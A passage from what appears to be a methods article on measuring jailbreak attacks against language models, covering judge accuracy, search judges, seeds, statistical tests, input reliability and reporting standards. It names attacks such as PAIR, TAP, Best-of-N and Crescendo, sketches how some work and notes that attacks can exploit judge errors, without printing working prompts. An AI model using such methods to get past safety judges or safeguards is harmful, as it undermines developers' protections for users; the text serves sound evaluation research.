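The researchers then selected 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They gave these to four other judges: HarmBench's classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption. Accuracy varied with the target model. On direct requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly classified 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the largest Gemma model.

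The judges may do better than a coin flip on ordinary responses, because the audit left out everything the screening judge had rejected. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 failed responses, 900 of them plain refusals and 100 confusing. A judge that rejects all the plain refusals and guesses at random on the rest has an FPR of about 5%. If another judge first removes the plain refusals, the same judge's FPR is about 50%. The audit is therefore better evidence of how far to trust a counted success than of overall accuracy, and it can't measure how many real successes the screening judge missed.

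The audit also suggests that false positives inflate Best-of-N's success rate unusually strongly. In one example, it had the highest success rate of the attacks before correction and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of accepted responses that are really harmful.

That is reasonable for an attack that stops at the first accepted response, but too harsh for one that collects several. At 25% precision, a single accepted response has a 25% chance of being real, but if errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is real is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The researchers themselves recommend collecting several accepted responses per request. Their example shows that Best-of-N's reported success can be badly inflated, but it doesn't show that Best-of-N is generally the weakest attack.

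They also released two datasets. One, ReliableBench, consists of the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate. The judges' average accuracy on these requests was still low, at 70%, and even that is probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy. Keeping only requests that are easy to judge also changes which harmful tasks the success rate covers.

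JudgeStressTest contains 971 responses on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label. It is useful for testing new judges, and it also shows that judges tend to make the same mistakes. When three were wrong about a response, the fourth usually was too.

### Two judges, five million responses

Beyer and colleagues compared HarmBench's classifier with a StrongREJECT judge on 5,269,564 responses from ten attacks against 25 models. The StrongREJECT judge consistently reported lower success rates, as expected from its stricter definition. The gap differed by up to 25% between attacks and up to 24% between models, so the choice of judge could change a ranking. Some attack runs didn't finish, and there were no human labels to check which judge was more accurate.

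Beyer and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two models' resistance to jailbreaks. According to an automatic judge, OpenAI's o1 resisted about 87.5% of the attacks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 79%. Human reviewers put the figures at 92% and 90%. The judge had underestimated both models' resistance, but Claude's by much more, which accounted for most of the gap it reported.

### Why other studies find better judges

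Several recent studies report much more accurate judges. Huang, Wang and colleagues give their judge a checklist for each request, with 4.3 items on average. The checklists reduced the variance between three judge models' scores by at least 76%. Two experts also checked 700 cases. They agreed with each other 93.4% of the time, and the main judge model agreed with one expert 97.1% of the time and with the other 94.9% of the time.

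*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes irrelevant material from a response before judging the rest. It correctly judged 97.3% of 330 responses to jailbreaks, none of which contained an explicit refusal. Only 73 were successes, so a judge that rejected everything, as one method in the comparison did, would have scored 78%. JailMeter's much more impressive result is that it recognised 94.5% of the real successes.

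*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on those 330 responses and on another 400 that included refusals. JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, did best on both sets. Its accuracy was 95.2% on the first set and 92.3% on the second, with FPRs of 3.9% and 5.8%. StrongREJECT and HarmBench did nearly as well.

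These results are hard to square with the audit, but HarmBench's classifier appears in several of the studies and makes a direct comparison possible:

| Study | Responses tested | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mu | 400, including refusals | 88.3% |
| Eiras and colleagues | 100, half of them harmful | 83% |
| Huang, Zhang and colleagues | 330 without explicit refusals | 80.3% |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Accepted by another judge, half of them harmful (direct requests, two targets) | 45% and 58% |

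The classifier is the same throughout, so the variation must come mainly from the responses and the labels. It did best on the set that included refusals and worst on responses that another judge had already misclassified.

The studies also define success differently. Huang, Zhang and colleagues require a complete answer to the request, whereas the audit counts partial compliance. A judge built for one definition will appear to make mistakes under the other. Huang, Zhang and colleagues also wrote the definition and the test for their own judge, which gives it an advantage. The evidence for JADES is stronger in this respect, because it also came first on the set made by JailMeter's developers.

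A rubric's accuracy also depends on the model that applies it. GPT-4o mini was 80.9% accurate when it applied StrongREJECT's rubric to the 330 responses, and it recognised only about a quarter of the real successes. In Mu's test on the same responses, an uncensored Qwen model applied the rubric with 93.0% accuracy. A paper that uses StrongREJECT therefore needs to name the model as well to fully identify its judge.

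Even the best of these judges isn't accurate enough to settle a comparison at large budgets. With a false positive rate of 3.9% and independent errors, it would accept at least one of 20 failed responses about 55% of the time. The true figure should be lower, because most failures in a real attack are easier to reject than those in the test, but finding out how much lower requires checking the attack's own responses.

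### When the judge also guides the search

Many attacks, including PAIR and TAP, use a judge during the search. GCG-REINFORCE uses one to optimise its string. If the same judge also decides the final result, the attack can succeed by finding inputs that the judge scores wrongly. Even if the attack isn't designed to do this, choosing the highest-scoring of many responses favours those the judge overrated.

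An attack that searches with the same judge used for the final score has an advantage over one that never consults the judge, such as GCG. The comparison then partly measures how well each attack has adapted to the judge. The solution is to leave each attack its own search judge and use a different one for the final score. Weakening the search judge or giving it to every attack wouldn't solve the problem, because some attacks have no use for one.

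The size of the effect is uncertain. Chouldechova and colleagues compared having the final judge pick the best of the repeated responses with having a separate scoring model pick it. Using the separate scorer lowered the success rate only modestly. But its developers had trained it the same way as the judge, so the two probably shared many errors. There were also no human labels to show whether the lost successes were real.

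Nguyen and colleagues' results don't show a consistent advantage for attacks that use the same model as the judge either. Their rubric-based judge used the model that guided PAIR, but it gave PAIR a much lower success rate than the classifier did. The rubric-based judge also ranked persuasion first, and the same model had written the persuasive inputs. Using a different model as the final judge would remove the doubt about whether the shared model affected the scores in both cases.

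### How to check the successes

Researchers should first write down what counts as a success, including whether partial answers count and whether the information has to be correct. They should then choose a final judge that none of the attacks uses, preferably one based on a model from a different developer, and fix its version, instructions and acceptance threshold before looking at any results.

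Evaluators should save every response, not just the one that ended the search, along with its place in the sequence of calls and the search judge's verdict. If possible, they should let each attack use its full budget. The final judge's verdicts on all the responses then give the curve of success rate against budget. With a complete log, evaluators can also measure separately how often at least one response succeeded and how often the response selected by the attack did. The second rate is more relevant to an attacker who won't read every response.

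People should then label a random sample for each attack at several budgets, such as 1, 20 and 100 calls. The sample should include both requests that the judge rejected and requests it accepted. Labellers should see the original request and the response, but not the name of the attack or the judge's verdict. At least two people should label each case, since even experts disagree. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend documenting the instructions, how the labellers resolved disagreements and how the study protected them from unnecessary exposure to harmful material. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples for a new attack, which is manageable, although checking several budgets would require more.

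The labels make it possible to correct the success rates. For attacks with one response per request, rearranging the formula at the start of this section gives

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the first example, the formula returns 50% for both attacks. The TPR and FPR must come from labels for the attack being evaluated, not from a judge's published test results. If the two rates are close, small errors in either will change the answer greatly, and the formula can produce a negative success rate.

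With several attempts per request, it is simpler to estimate how many accepted requests contain a real success and how many rejected ones contain a success that the judge missed. For two hypothetical attacks at 100 calls:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests accepted by the judge | 80% | 65% |
| Accepted requests with a real success | 60% | 90% |
| Rejected requests with a missed success | 5% | 10% |
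| Corrected ASR | 49% | 62% |

A's corrected rate is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 49%, so B is ahead after the correction. Finding missed successes can take a lot of work, because a rejected request may have 100 responses. Labellers could read only the few that the judge scored highest, but the paper should then present the corrected rate as a lower bound. The corrected rates also need wider confidence intervals than the raw ones, because they depend on a sample of labels.

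The final check is to run a second judge on the same saved responses, preferably one with a different method as well as a different model. If the ranking changes, people should label more of the responses on which the judges disagree, and a winner should be named only if the human labels support one. An unchanged ranking is reassuring but doesn't replace the human labels, because nearly all the judges gave the same wrong verdict for some requests in the audit.

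## Seeds, repeated runs and statistical tests

Even with a perfect judge, a tester who ran the same comparison twice would usually get two different sets of success rates. Before calling one attack better, the tester needs to know how large a lead luck alone could produce. Luck enters in five places:

- the attack's own random choices, such as GCG's token swaps;
- the attacker model's sampling, in attacks such as PAIR and TAP;
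- the target's sampling;
- the judge, if it is a language model with a temperature above zero;
- the draw of requests, since another 100 requests might be easier or harder.

Repeating a run on the same requests shows how much the results vary because of the random choices, the sampling and the judge combined, but not how much they would vary with a different set of requests.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) varied several of these sources separately, using four attacks, five open target models and two judges. In one test of the judge's temperature, they asked the judge for ten verdicts and counted a success only if all ten were "harmful". The success rate for Crescendo, an attack that works up to the request over several turns of conversation, was 86% with the judge's temperature at zero and 32% with it at 1. At zero, repeated verdicts never disagreed. Setting the judge's temperature to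 zero therefore removes this source of randomness, although the repeated verdict may still be wrong.

Monteuuis and colleagues also ran the attacks with five seeds each. In most set-ups the success rate varied by at most 20 points between seeds, but with Best-of-N and the larger judge it varied by as much as 50. The test set had only ten requests, so each one was worth 10 points. If every request has a 50% chance of success, the best and worst of five runs on ten requests will typically differ by about 37 points by chance alone, compared with about 8 points on 200 requests. They conclude that papers that only rank attacks needn't report the seed, but ten requests are too few to establish that.

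### What a seed fixes

A computer generates "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues describe fixing the random number generator and storing the seed as a common way to make a run replicable. This works fairly well for an attack on an open model that runs on the tester's own machine, if the software, hardware and batch size also stay the same. Even then, Monteuuis and colleagues found that some models' outputs varied at a temperature of zero.

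On a hosted model, the tester's seed fixes much less. It controls which alterations Best-of-N tries, for example, but the provider's computers sample the target's responses. Some services may accept a seed with the input, but the tester still doesn't control the hardware, the batching or updates to the model. Small differences also grow during a run, because once the target gives PAIR a different response, the attacker model writes a different revision, which changes the rest of the run. A log of the responses is therefore a better record than the seed.

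A seed listed in a paper may not have fixed what readers assume. Nguyen and colleagues include a seed of 0 among their settings and say they kept these settings when they sent each plain request 100 times to Llama 2. The success rate rose from 0%, which couldn't have happened if the seed had fixed the sampling, because all 100 responses to a request would have been identical.

### Typical runs and lucky runs

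Researchers who run a randomised algorithm several times sometimes report only the best result. Eiben and Jelasity defended this practice in optimisation, arguing that the best result is what a user wants. In *How to assess and report the performance of a stochastic algorithm*, Birattari and Dorigo (2007) set out to refute the main argument for the practice and recommended reporting the mean instead. According to Ivković, Jakobović and Golub (2016), in *Measuring performance of optimization algorithms in evolutionary computation*, they objected that another researcher can't reproduce a best result, so it can't measure an algorithm's performance.

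Ivković and colleagues accept the objection but would still report a solution that beats every known one, because it gives information about the problem rather than the algorithm. Similarly, a single lucky run of a jailbreak algorithm can prove that a weakness exists.

Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of success on each of 100 requests within 20 target calls, and the tester runs it ten times.

| What the tester reports | Expected success rate | Target calls allowed per request |
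|---|---|---|
| The average run | 50% | 20 |
| The best single run | about 58% | 200 |
| Requests on which any run succeeded | 99.9% | 200 |

Keeping the best of R runs, each with a budget of B, takes a total budget of R × B. The 99.9% is a legitimate result for an attack that restarts every 20 calls, but it should be plotted at 200 calls on the success-budget curve. The 58% isn't useful to anyone, because an attacker who did all ten runs would keep the successes from every one of them.

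Ivković and colleagues prefer quantiles, such as the median, to the mean, partly because some runs may never reach the required quality, which leaves the mean running time undefined. If 70% of an attack's repeated runs on a request succeed, the median number of calls is still defined.

### The uncertainty in one success rate

An attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 requests has a measured success rate of 50%. Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for the underlying rate. They use the Clopper-Pearson method, which excludes a rate if the chance of 75 or more successes, or the chance of 75 or fewer, would be below 2.5%.

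The method also works when an attack never succeeds. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes on n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives the upper limit,

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

For 100 requests that is about 3.6%. (A one-sided 95% bound, which uses 0.05 instead of 0.025, is 3.0%.)

| Requests | Interval if half succeed | Upper limit if none succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35.5% to 64.5% | 7.1% |
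| 100 | 39.8% to 60.2% | 3.6% |
| 150 | 41.7% to 58.3% | 2.4% |
| 200 | 42.9% to 57.1% | 1.8% |
| 400 | 45.0% to 55.0% | 0.9% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many requests. Extra attempts on the same requests don't narrow it in the same way. If an attack makes ten attempts on each of 100 requests and all of them fail, the tester can't treat this as zero successes in 1,000 independent trials. The attack might still succeed within ten attempts on up to 3.6% of requests.

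These intervals account only for chance. For example, Rainbow Teaming had a suspicious score of 0 out of 200 against the larger gpt-oss model. The upper limit for that score is 1.8%, but the method reached 22% with a different attacker model.

The calculation also assumes that the requests are a random sample of the tasks the claim is about. Böhme points out in *Adversarial Benchmarking* that significance tests depend on the same assumption. Nobody drew the common test sets at random from all harmful requests, so the intervals are best read as a lower bound on a result's uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues also mention the target's sampling as another source of noise. The interval already covers that noise when each request gets one independent run, but a different mix of requests could add a good deal more uncertainty.

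Beyer and colleagues report that papers rarely give any measure of uncertainty. They calculate that key results in a paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI would have been inconclusive at the usual 5% significance level if the paper had used only public test sets.

### Comparing two attacks on the same requests

Suppose attack A succeeds on 70 of 100 requests and attack B on 60 of the same 100. Two of the many ways this could happen are:

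| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 52 | 58 |
| Only A succeeds | 18 | 12 |
| Only B succeeds | 8 | 2 |
| Neither succeeds | 22 | 28 |

McNemar's test uses only the requests on which the attacks differ. If the attacks were equally good, each of these would be as likely to go to A as to B, like a coin toss. In case 1, A wins 18 of 26 tosses. The chance of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, is

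2 × [C(26, 0) + C(26, 1) + … + C(26, 8)] / 2²⁶ ≈ 0.08.

In case 2, A wins 12 of 14, and the same calculation gives a p-value of about 0.01. The lead is 10 points in both cases, but only the one in case 2 is significant at the 5% level.

Pairing matters because requests differ so much in difficulty. If A and B had faced separate sets of 100 requests, A might lead because its set was easier, and a standard test for two independent samples would give a p-value of about 0.14. Testing both attacks on the same requests rules out that explanation. The more the attacks agree on which requests are easy, the less often they differ by luck, so a 10-point lead is stronger evidence that A is better.

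The tester should choose the statistical test before seeing the results, because the choice can change whether a difference is significant. For case 1, a common approximation to McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.0499, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, whereas the exact version gives 0.08.

Readers can't run a paired test if a paper publishes only success rates, because the test requires each algorithm's result on each request. In the HarmBench tests by He and colleagues against the smaller Llama model, Best-of-N succeeded on 192 of 200 requests and TAP on 183. These totals don't show how many requests both algorithms failed on. If TAP failed on every request that Best-of-N failed on, then only Best-of-N succeeded on nine requests, TAP never succeeded alone, and p is about 0.004. If they never failed on the same request, then only Best-of-N succeeded on 17 requests, only TAP succeeded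 on 8, and p is about 0.11.

Success rates alone are sometimes enough to test whether a difference is statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on 50 requests against Vicuna. An attack called rewriting, which has the target model rephrase the request, beat DeepInception by 64% to 32%. They then gave DeepInception five responses per request instead of one and cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, after which DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. They didn't repeat the full experiment and don't claim statistical significance. But even under the least favourable assumption about how many requests both attacks succeeded on, the exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the first lead and 0.0001 for the second. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be due to luck in the draw of requests, though the experiment can't separate the effect of more responses from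 that of fewer searches.

### Several runs on each request

McNemar's test needs one yes-or-no result per attack and request. With several runs per request, the tester can use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. Calculate each attack's average success on each request over all its runs.
2. Draw 100 requests at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
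3. Calculate the difference between the two attacks' success rates on the drawn requests, keeping both attacks' results for a request together.
4. Repeat the drawing and the calculation several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Confidence intervals for an attack's success rate should come from resampling requests, not individual runs. Suppose an attack always succeeds on 50 of 100 requests and never on the others. Ten runs per request give 500 successes in 1,000 runs. Treating these as 1,000 independent results would give an interval of about 47% to 53%, whereas resampling requests gives about 40% to 60%. The wider interval is the right one because the 900 extra runs added no information about how the attack would do on new requests.

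The bootstrap fails when an attack never succeeds, because every resample also contains zero successes and the interval has zero width. The exact upper bound, which is 3.6% for 100 requests, is better in that case.

Ehghaghi and colleagues used ten seeds for every combination of model, attack and test set, which is unusually thorough. They say they resampled the requests 1,000 times and then combined the results across seeds with a t-distribution, a standard way to estimate uncertainty from a few runs. For GCG against one version of Tulu 3, they report a success rate of 31%, plus or minus 1 point, on 200 requests. That margin is too narrow to include the uncertainty from sampling the requests. Ten seeds on 200 requests give 2,000 runs, and even if these were independent and every request had the same 31% chance of success, the margin would be about 2 points. It would be wider if some requests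 were harder than others. The interval almost certainly describes how much the result would vary if someone reran the attack on the same 200 requests. This is useful for checking a replication, but the margin for generalising to other requests would be closer to 6 points.

Some attacks share a component between requests, such as a trained attacker model or an archive of successful strategies. If one training run happens to go well, the attack does better on every request. Resampling the requests won't show that the run was lucky, so the tester has to repeat the training too.

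Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, has the same problem, because each run trains a new program. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims and that even 30 may be too few if the results are very skewed. These numbers apply to training runs, not to repeated runs on the same request by an attack that starts afresh each time.

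The same guide distinguishes confidence intervals, which describe uncertainty about the average run, from tolerance intervals, which describe the range in which most individual runs fall. If ten trained versions of an attack average a 60% success rate with a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about 56% to 64%. A tolerance interval meant to contain 95% of versions, with 95% confidence and assuming a normal distribution, is 43% to 77%. The tolerance interval is more relevant to someone who can train the attack only once.

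### Bands on a success-budget curve

The bootstrap also gives a band around a success-budget curve. The tester recalculates the whole curve for each resample of requests, then takes the middle 95% of the values at each budget. He et al. calculated request-level bootstrap intervals for their curves in this or a similar way.

Neighbouring points on a curve of performance against budget aren't independent evidence. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues note that an algorithm's performance is a series of random variables, one for each step, and that these are usually highly correlated. An attack that gets lucky on its first few calls stays above its expected performance for a while. If one attack leads another at every budget from 10 to 30 calls, those 21 leads therefore aren't separate confirmations that it is better.

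A band built this way has roughly a 95% chance of containing the true success rate at any one budget, but a lower chance of containing the entire curve. To get a band for the entire curve, the tester can record the largest gap between each resampled curve and the original, find the 95th percentile of these gaps, and draw the band that far above and below the original. This wider band is the right one for a claim such as "A is ahead somewhere between 1 and 100 calls".

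Plotting the difference between two attacks' curves, with its own band, is better than checking whether their separate bands overlap. In case 2 above, the separate intervals overlap considerably (60% to 79% for A and 50% to 70% for B), yet the paired test gives a p-value of 0.01. The overlapping intervals in He and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, but they don't show that the attacks were equally good.

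### More requests or more seeds?

With 1,000 runs, a tester could run an attack once on each of 1,000 requests or ten times on each of 100. Campelo and Wanner (2020) recount a result by Birattari that the best way to estimate average performance is to use as many problem instances (here, requests) as possible, even if that leaves only one run for each.

The reason is visible in the formula for the variance of the measured success rate. Let V₁ be the variance in the chance of success between requests and V₂ the average variance between runs on the same request. With n requests and R runs on each, the variance is

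V₁/n + V₂/(nR).

If the total number of runs, nR, is fixed, the second term doesn't change, and the first is smallest when n is as large as possible. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of success on half of the requests and a 10% chance on the rest:

| Requests | Runs per request | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | ±3.1 points |
| 200 | 5 | ±5.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | ±8.1 points |

Testers often run out of good requests first. With the 200 standard requests in HarmBench, one run on each gives a margin of error of 6.9 points in this example. Five runs on each reduce it to 5.8, and even unlimited runs can't bring it below 5.5. Adding near-copies to reach 1,000 requests wouldn't help either.

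However, Campelo and Wanner note that one run provides very little information about any particular instance, which here is a request. Finding out whether an attack cannot succeed on a request or was just unlucky requires repeated runs, which take many calls. Five successes in ten runs are compatible with a true chance between 19% and 81%. A sensible compromise is to run every attack once on all the requests and then several more times on a random subset, which shows how much the results vary between runs.

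*A Statistical Analysis for Per-Instance Evaluation of Stochastic Optimizers* (Noori, Valiante and Rozada, 2025) works out how many times to run an optimiser on one problem to estimate its performance to a given accuracy, and proposes an algorithm that adjusts the number as the experiment proceeds. The algorithm is designed to give an accurate estimate, whatever its value. By contrast, adding runs until one attack is significantly ahead makes the stopping point depend on the result, and repeated checks will eventually produce many false leads.

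Too few runs can also mislead automatic tuning. *Analyzing the Impact of Undersampling* (2022) found that tuning programs may choose a poor configuration that scored well by chance, even after trying better ones. It also found that 15 runs, the default number suggested for the COCO platform, can be too few to rank numerical optimisers reliably.

### Correcting for many comparisons

He and colleagues tested 11 attacks, which makes 55 possible pairs. If all the attacks were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce two or three significant differences by chance, on average. Repeating these tests on five targets at four budgets would make 1,100 comparisons and produce about 55 false positives.

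The Bonferroni correction, which is the simplest, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 55 pairs, each p-value must be below about 0.0009. Holm's method gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m for m comparisons, the second with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on. It stops at the first p-value that fails. With three p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0167 and only the first passes. Holm's thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three pass.

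It also helps to make fewer comparisons. A researcher who wants to know whether a new attack beats ten older ones needs ten tests, not 55. They can also name one target and one budget as the main comparison before starting. Even with ten tests, the p-value of 0.01 from case 2 wouldn't be enough, because the smallest of the ten p-values must be below 0.005. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) warns that testing differences between the ranks of several algorithms takes relatively many runs.

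A rougher check is to split the requests at random into two halves and compare how the algorithms rank on each. Böhme describes a case from fuzzing, which searches for software bugs by feeding programs unusual inputs. Researchers ranked fuzzers by the bugs they found in one set of programs and used that ranking to predict their ranking by bugs found in another set. Ranking the fuzzers by how much code they had exercised often gave a better prediction, because bugs are so rare that bug counts are noisy. Success rates based on a handful of jailbreaks could be just as unstable.

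### Does a successful input work again?

Repeating an attack can mean repeating the search or sending the target the same input that an earlier search found. Repeating the search starts the whole attack again with a new seed and a full budget, and it may succeed with a different input. The success rates in this section so far are for the search.

An attack's success rate and the reliability of a single input it finds are different measures. An attack can succeed on 80% of requests by finding inputs that each work only half the time. Monteuuis and colleagues begin with an input that worked in 5 of 10 attempts, taken from an attack with a published success rate of 80%. They treat this as a sign that published rates are inflated, but the two figures are compatible. The success rate matters to an attacker who needs one answer, while reliability matters to someone who wants to reuse the input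 or a developer who wants to check whether a patch has stopped it.

To measure reliability, they propose Consistency for Attack Success (CAS). If rⱼ is 1 when run j succeeds and 0 when it fails, then

CAS = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k,

which is 1 only if all k runs succeed. An input that works with probability q passes with probability qᵏ, if the runs are independent. This is the opposite of best-of-K success. With q = 0.8, an input has a 33% chance of succeeding five times out of five and a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once.

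CAS comes in two versions. CAS-gen sends the input to the target k times with different seeds during the search and accepts it only if the judge classifies every response as harmful. CAS-eval runs the judge repeatedly instead. When Monteuuis and colleagues raised the number of verdicts CAS-eval required from one to ten, success rates fell by 12 to 24 points. PAIR's, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. Success rates didn't fall when the judge's temperature was zero, so the drop reflects an inconsistent judge, not unreliable inputs. CAS-gen is the better test of an input. Its extra calls should count toward the attack's budget, since accepting an input with k = 10 takes at least ten target calls instead of one.

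An input's reliability must be measured on new runs. The search kept the input because it had already succeeded, so counting that success would exaggerate its reliability. If an attack tries 100 inputs that each have a 1% chance of working, it has a 63% chance of at least one success, but the input it finds will still work only 1% of the time. This selection may partly explain why most responses were harmless when Hughes and colleagues resubmitted inputs found by Best-of-N.

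Requiring k successes out of k also discards information, because an input that works nine times out of ten gets the same score as one that never works again. Papers should report the number of successes as well. Even ten successes in ten fresh runs are compatible with an input that works only 69% of the time.

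## What to report, and how current leaderboards measure up

Readers can check a comparison only if the paper records how the tester ran it. Operations researchers began writing rules for such records in the 1970s.

### Reporting rules in operations research

*On Reporting Computational Experiments with Mathematical Software* (Crowder, Dembo and Mulvey, 1979) observed that many papers used experiments to rank programs, although no standards existed for running the experiments or presenting the results. It summarized points for authors and evaluators to consider. In 1981 the journal *Operations Research* published guidelines by the same three people and two colleagues. According to *MPS Guidelines for Reporting Results of Computational Experiments* (Lustig and Saltzman), these appeared in an editorial that the journal left out of its table of contents.

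*Guidelines for reporting results of computational experiments* (Jackson, Boggs and colleagues, 1991) revised the earlier rules after various claims about Karmarkar's algorithm, then a new method for linear programming. It clarified those rules and set out principles instead of a step-by-step procedure. It was meant for editors and referees as well as authors.

In *Designing and Reporting on Computational Experiments with Heuristic Methods*, Barr, Golden and colleagues (1995) asked authors to explain how they chose each setting and estimate how long the tuning took. If a heuristic makes random choices, the reported time should cover every run, including those that didn't produce the best solution. They also asked authors to release their code, input and output files, and complete solutions. Researchers had been unable to replicate several published results, and without the solutions nobody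 could tell whether the numbers were correct or contained typing errors.

Johnson (2001), in *A Theoretician's Guide to the Experimental Analysis of Algorithms*, gave ten principles, including reproducibility, comparability and reporting the full story. One of his examples is simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to find a better one later. Several early papers claimed that other methods always beat it, but they had used settings that severely limited its running time. It did very well when later experiments let it run much longer. Reporting both the cap on an attack's search and the attack's usual search length would help readers notice the same problem in a jailbreak paper.

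Many authors seem to have ignored the rules. Barr and colleagues wrote, 16 years after the first guidelines, that rigorous reporting was still in its infancy. Johnson, who had surveyed the literature on the travelling salesman problem, had seen many more seriously defective papers than good ones. These are experienced readers' impressions rather than counts, so they can't show whether reporting improved after 1979, but publishing guidelines clearly didn't solve the problem.

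### A one-page record

The record below is for an invented study in which the developers of a new attack, X, compare it with an older one, Y.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | X succeeds on more requests than Y within 50 target calls |
| Attacks | X, version 1.2; Y, its developers' code, within 3 points of its published success rate when run under the original conditions |
| Access | Text only; no model weights |
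| Target | One open model: exact version, 16-bit weights, developer's chat template, no system message, temperature 0.7, at most 1,024 tokens per response |
| Requests | All 200 standard HarmBench requests; identifiers in the log; no exclusions |
| Budget | 50 target calls per request; no early stopping; Y normally stops at 60 |
| Other calls per request | X: 50 attacker calls and 50 search-judge calls; Y: 20 and 50 |
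| Costs shared between requests | None |
| Tuning | Ten settings for each attack on 30 separate requests; 15,000 target calls each |
| Final judge | Model, version, instructions and threshold fixed in advance; neither attack uses it |
| ASR at 1, 10 and 50 calls | X: 9%, 38%, 62%; Y: 14%, 36%, 52% |
| Baselines at 50 calls | Plain request: 21%; Best-of-N: 47% |
| Paired results at 50 calls | Both succeed on 86 requests, only X on 38, only Y on 18, neither on 58; exact p ≈ 0.01 |
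| Human check | Per attack, 50 accepted and 50 rejected requests; real successes: X 45 and 2, Y 47 and 1 |
| Lead at 50 calls | 10 points (95% interval 3 to 17); after correction for judging errors, 7.5 points (roughly −2 to 17) |
| Repeated runs | One run on every request, five on a random 40; seeds in the log |
| Interests | X's developers designed and ran the study |
| Availability | Code and text-free log public; inputs and responses on request |

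A typical abstract would report only that X beat Y by 62% to 52%. The record also shows that Y is ahead at one call, that X makes more than twice as many attacker calls, and that Y is only 5 points better than Best-of-N. X's lead is statistically significant before the correction for judging errors but not after it. X may still be the better attack, but the study needs more human labels or more requests to show it.

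For a commercial target, the record should also include the test dates and the number of calls the provider filtered. For a gradient-based attack, it should also include the number of steps and an estimate of FLOPs. A study with several targets should report each target's results separately.

### Logs that let others recompute the results

The record summarises a log with one row per model call. Each row should contain:

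- the request's identifier, the attack, the run, the seed and the call's position in the run;
- the model's exact version, its role (target, attacker, search judge or final judge) and the time;
- the tokens read and written, the price, and whether the provider filtered the call or it failed;
- the final judge's verdict, the search judge's score and any human label;
- whether the attack selected this response as its final answer;
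- a reference to the stored text.

Gradient steps need their own rows.

In the invented study, two attacks and two baselines each make 50 target calls on each of 200 requests, so the log has 40,000 rows for target calls. From these rows, a reader can recalculate the success rate at every budget, draw the curve, run a paired test and count the calls per success. None of this requires the text of an input or response, so authors can publish most of the log without revealing how to attack a model.

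Researchers need the text to apply a new judge, relabel responses or find errors in the chat template. The advice from Barr and colleagues is difficult to follow here because a complete solution to a jailbreak problem is a working attack, often with a harmful response attached, whereas a solution to the travelling salesman problem is a harmless list of cities. JailbreakBench publishes the inputs submitted to it, which makes results easy to check but the inputs easy to misuse or patch.

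FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, restricts access instead. The public version of its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) omits operational details. Governments, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers can request the full version, and the tested companies received it before publication to correct factual errors.

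Authors could also offer to run other people's judges on the stored responses and return only the verdicts. To show that they haven't changed the texts since publication, they can put a cryptographic hash of each one in the public log. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and even a small edit changes it. This prevents later substitutions, but it doesn't prove that the original log was accurate.

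Researchers also face legal uncertainty. Gleave warns in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that probing for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies and that legal protections for security research may not clearly apply. Someone who publishes a detailed log of attacks on a commercial model may be documenting their own breach of the provider's terms. Getting the provider's permission before the test would help, but a provider that can refuse permission has some control over which results appear.

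### Five leaderboards

Five public benchmarks, three of them mentioned above, illustrate the choices. The fourth is the AILuminate jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. The benchmark measures how much a model's safety score falls when testers apply jailbreaks to the requests. The fifth is FAR.AI's leaderboard.

| Leaderboard | Ranks | Holds equal | Leaves unequal | Edition |
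|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Attacks and models | Requests, response length, judge | Attack budgets | 2024, with 18 attacks and 33 models |
| JailbreakBench | Attacks and defences | Requests, target settings, judge | Attack budgets and access to the target | 2024, with targets no newer than GPT-4 |
| *Jailbreak Foundry* | Attacks and models | Requests, software, judge | Attack settings and budgets | 2026, with 30 attacks and 10 models |
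| AILuminate jailbreak benchmark | Models | Requests, attacks, scoring method | Models' safety before the attack, which it subtracts | Version 0.5, October 2025 |
| Timm and colleagues | Models with their safeguards | Attack pool, requests, judges | Reasoning level and response limit | July 2026 |

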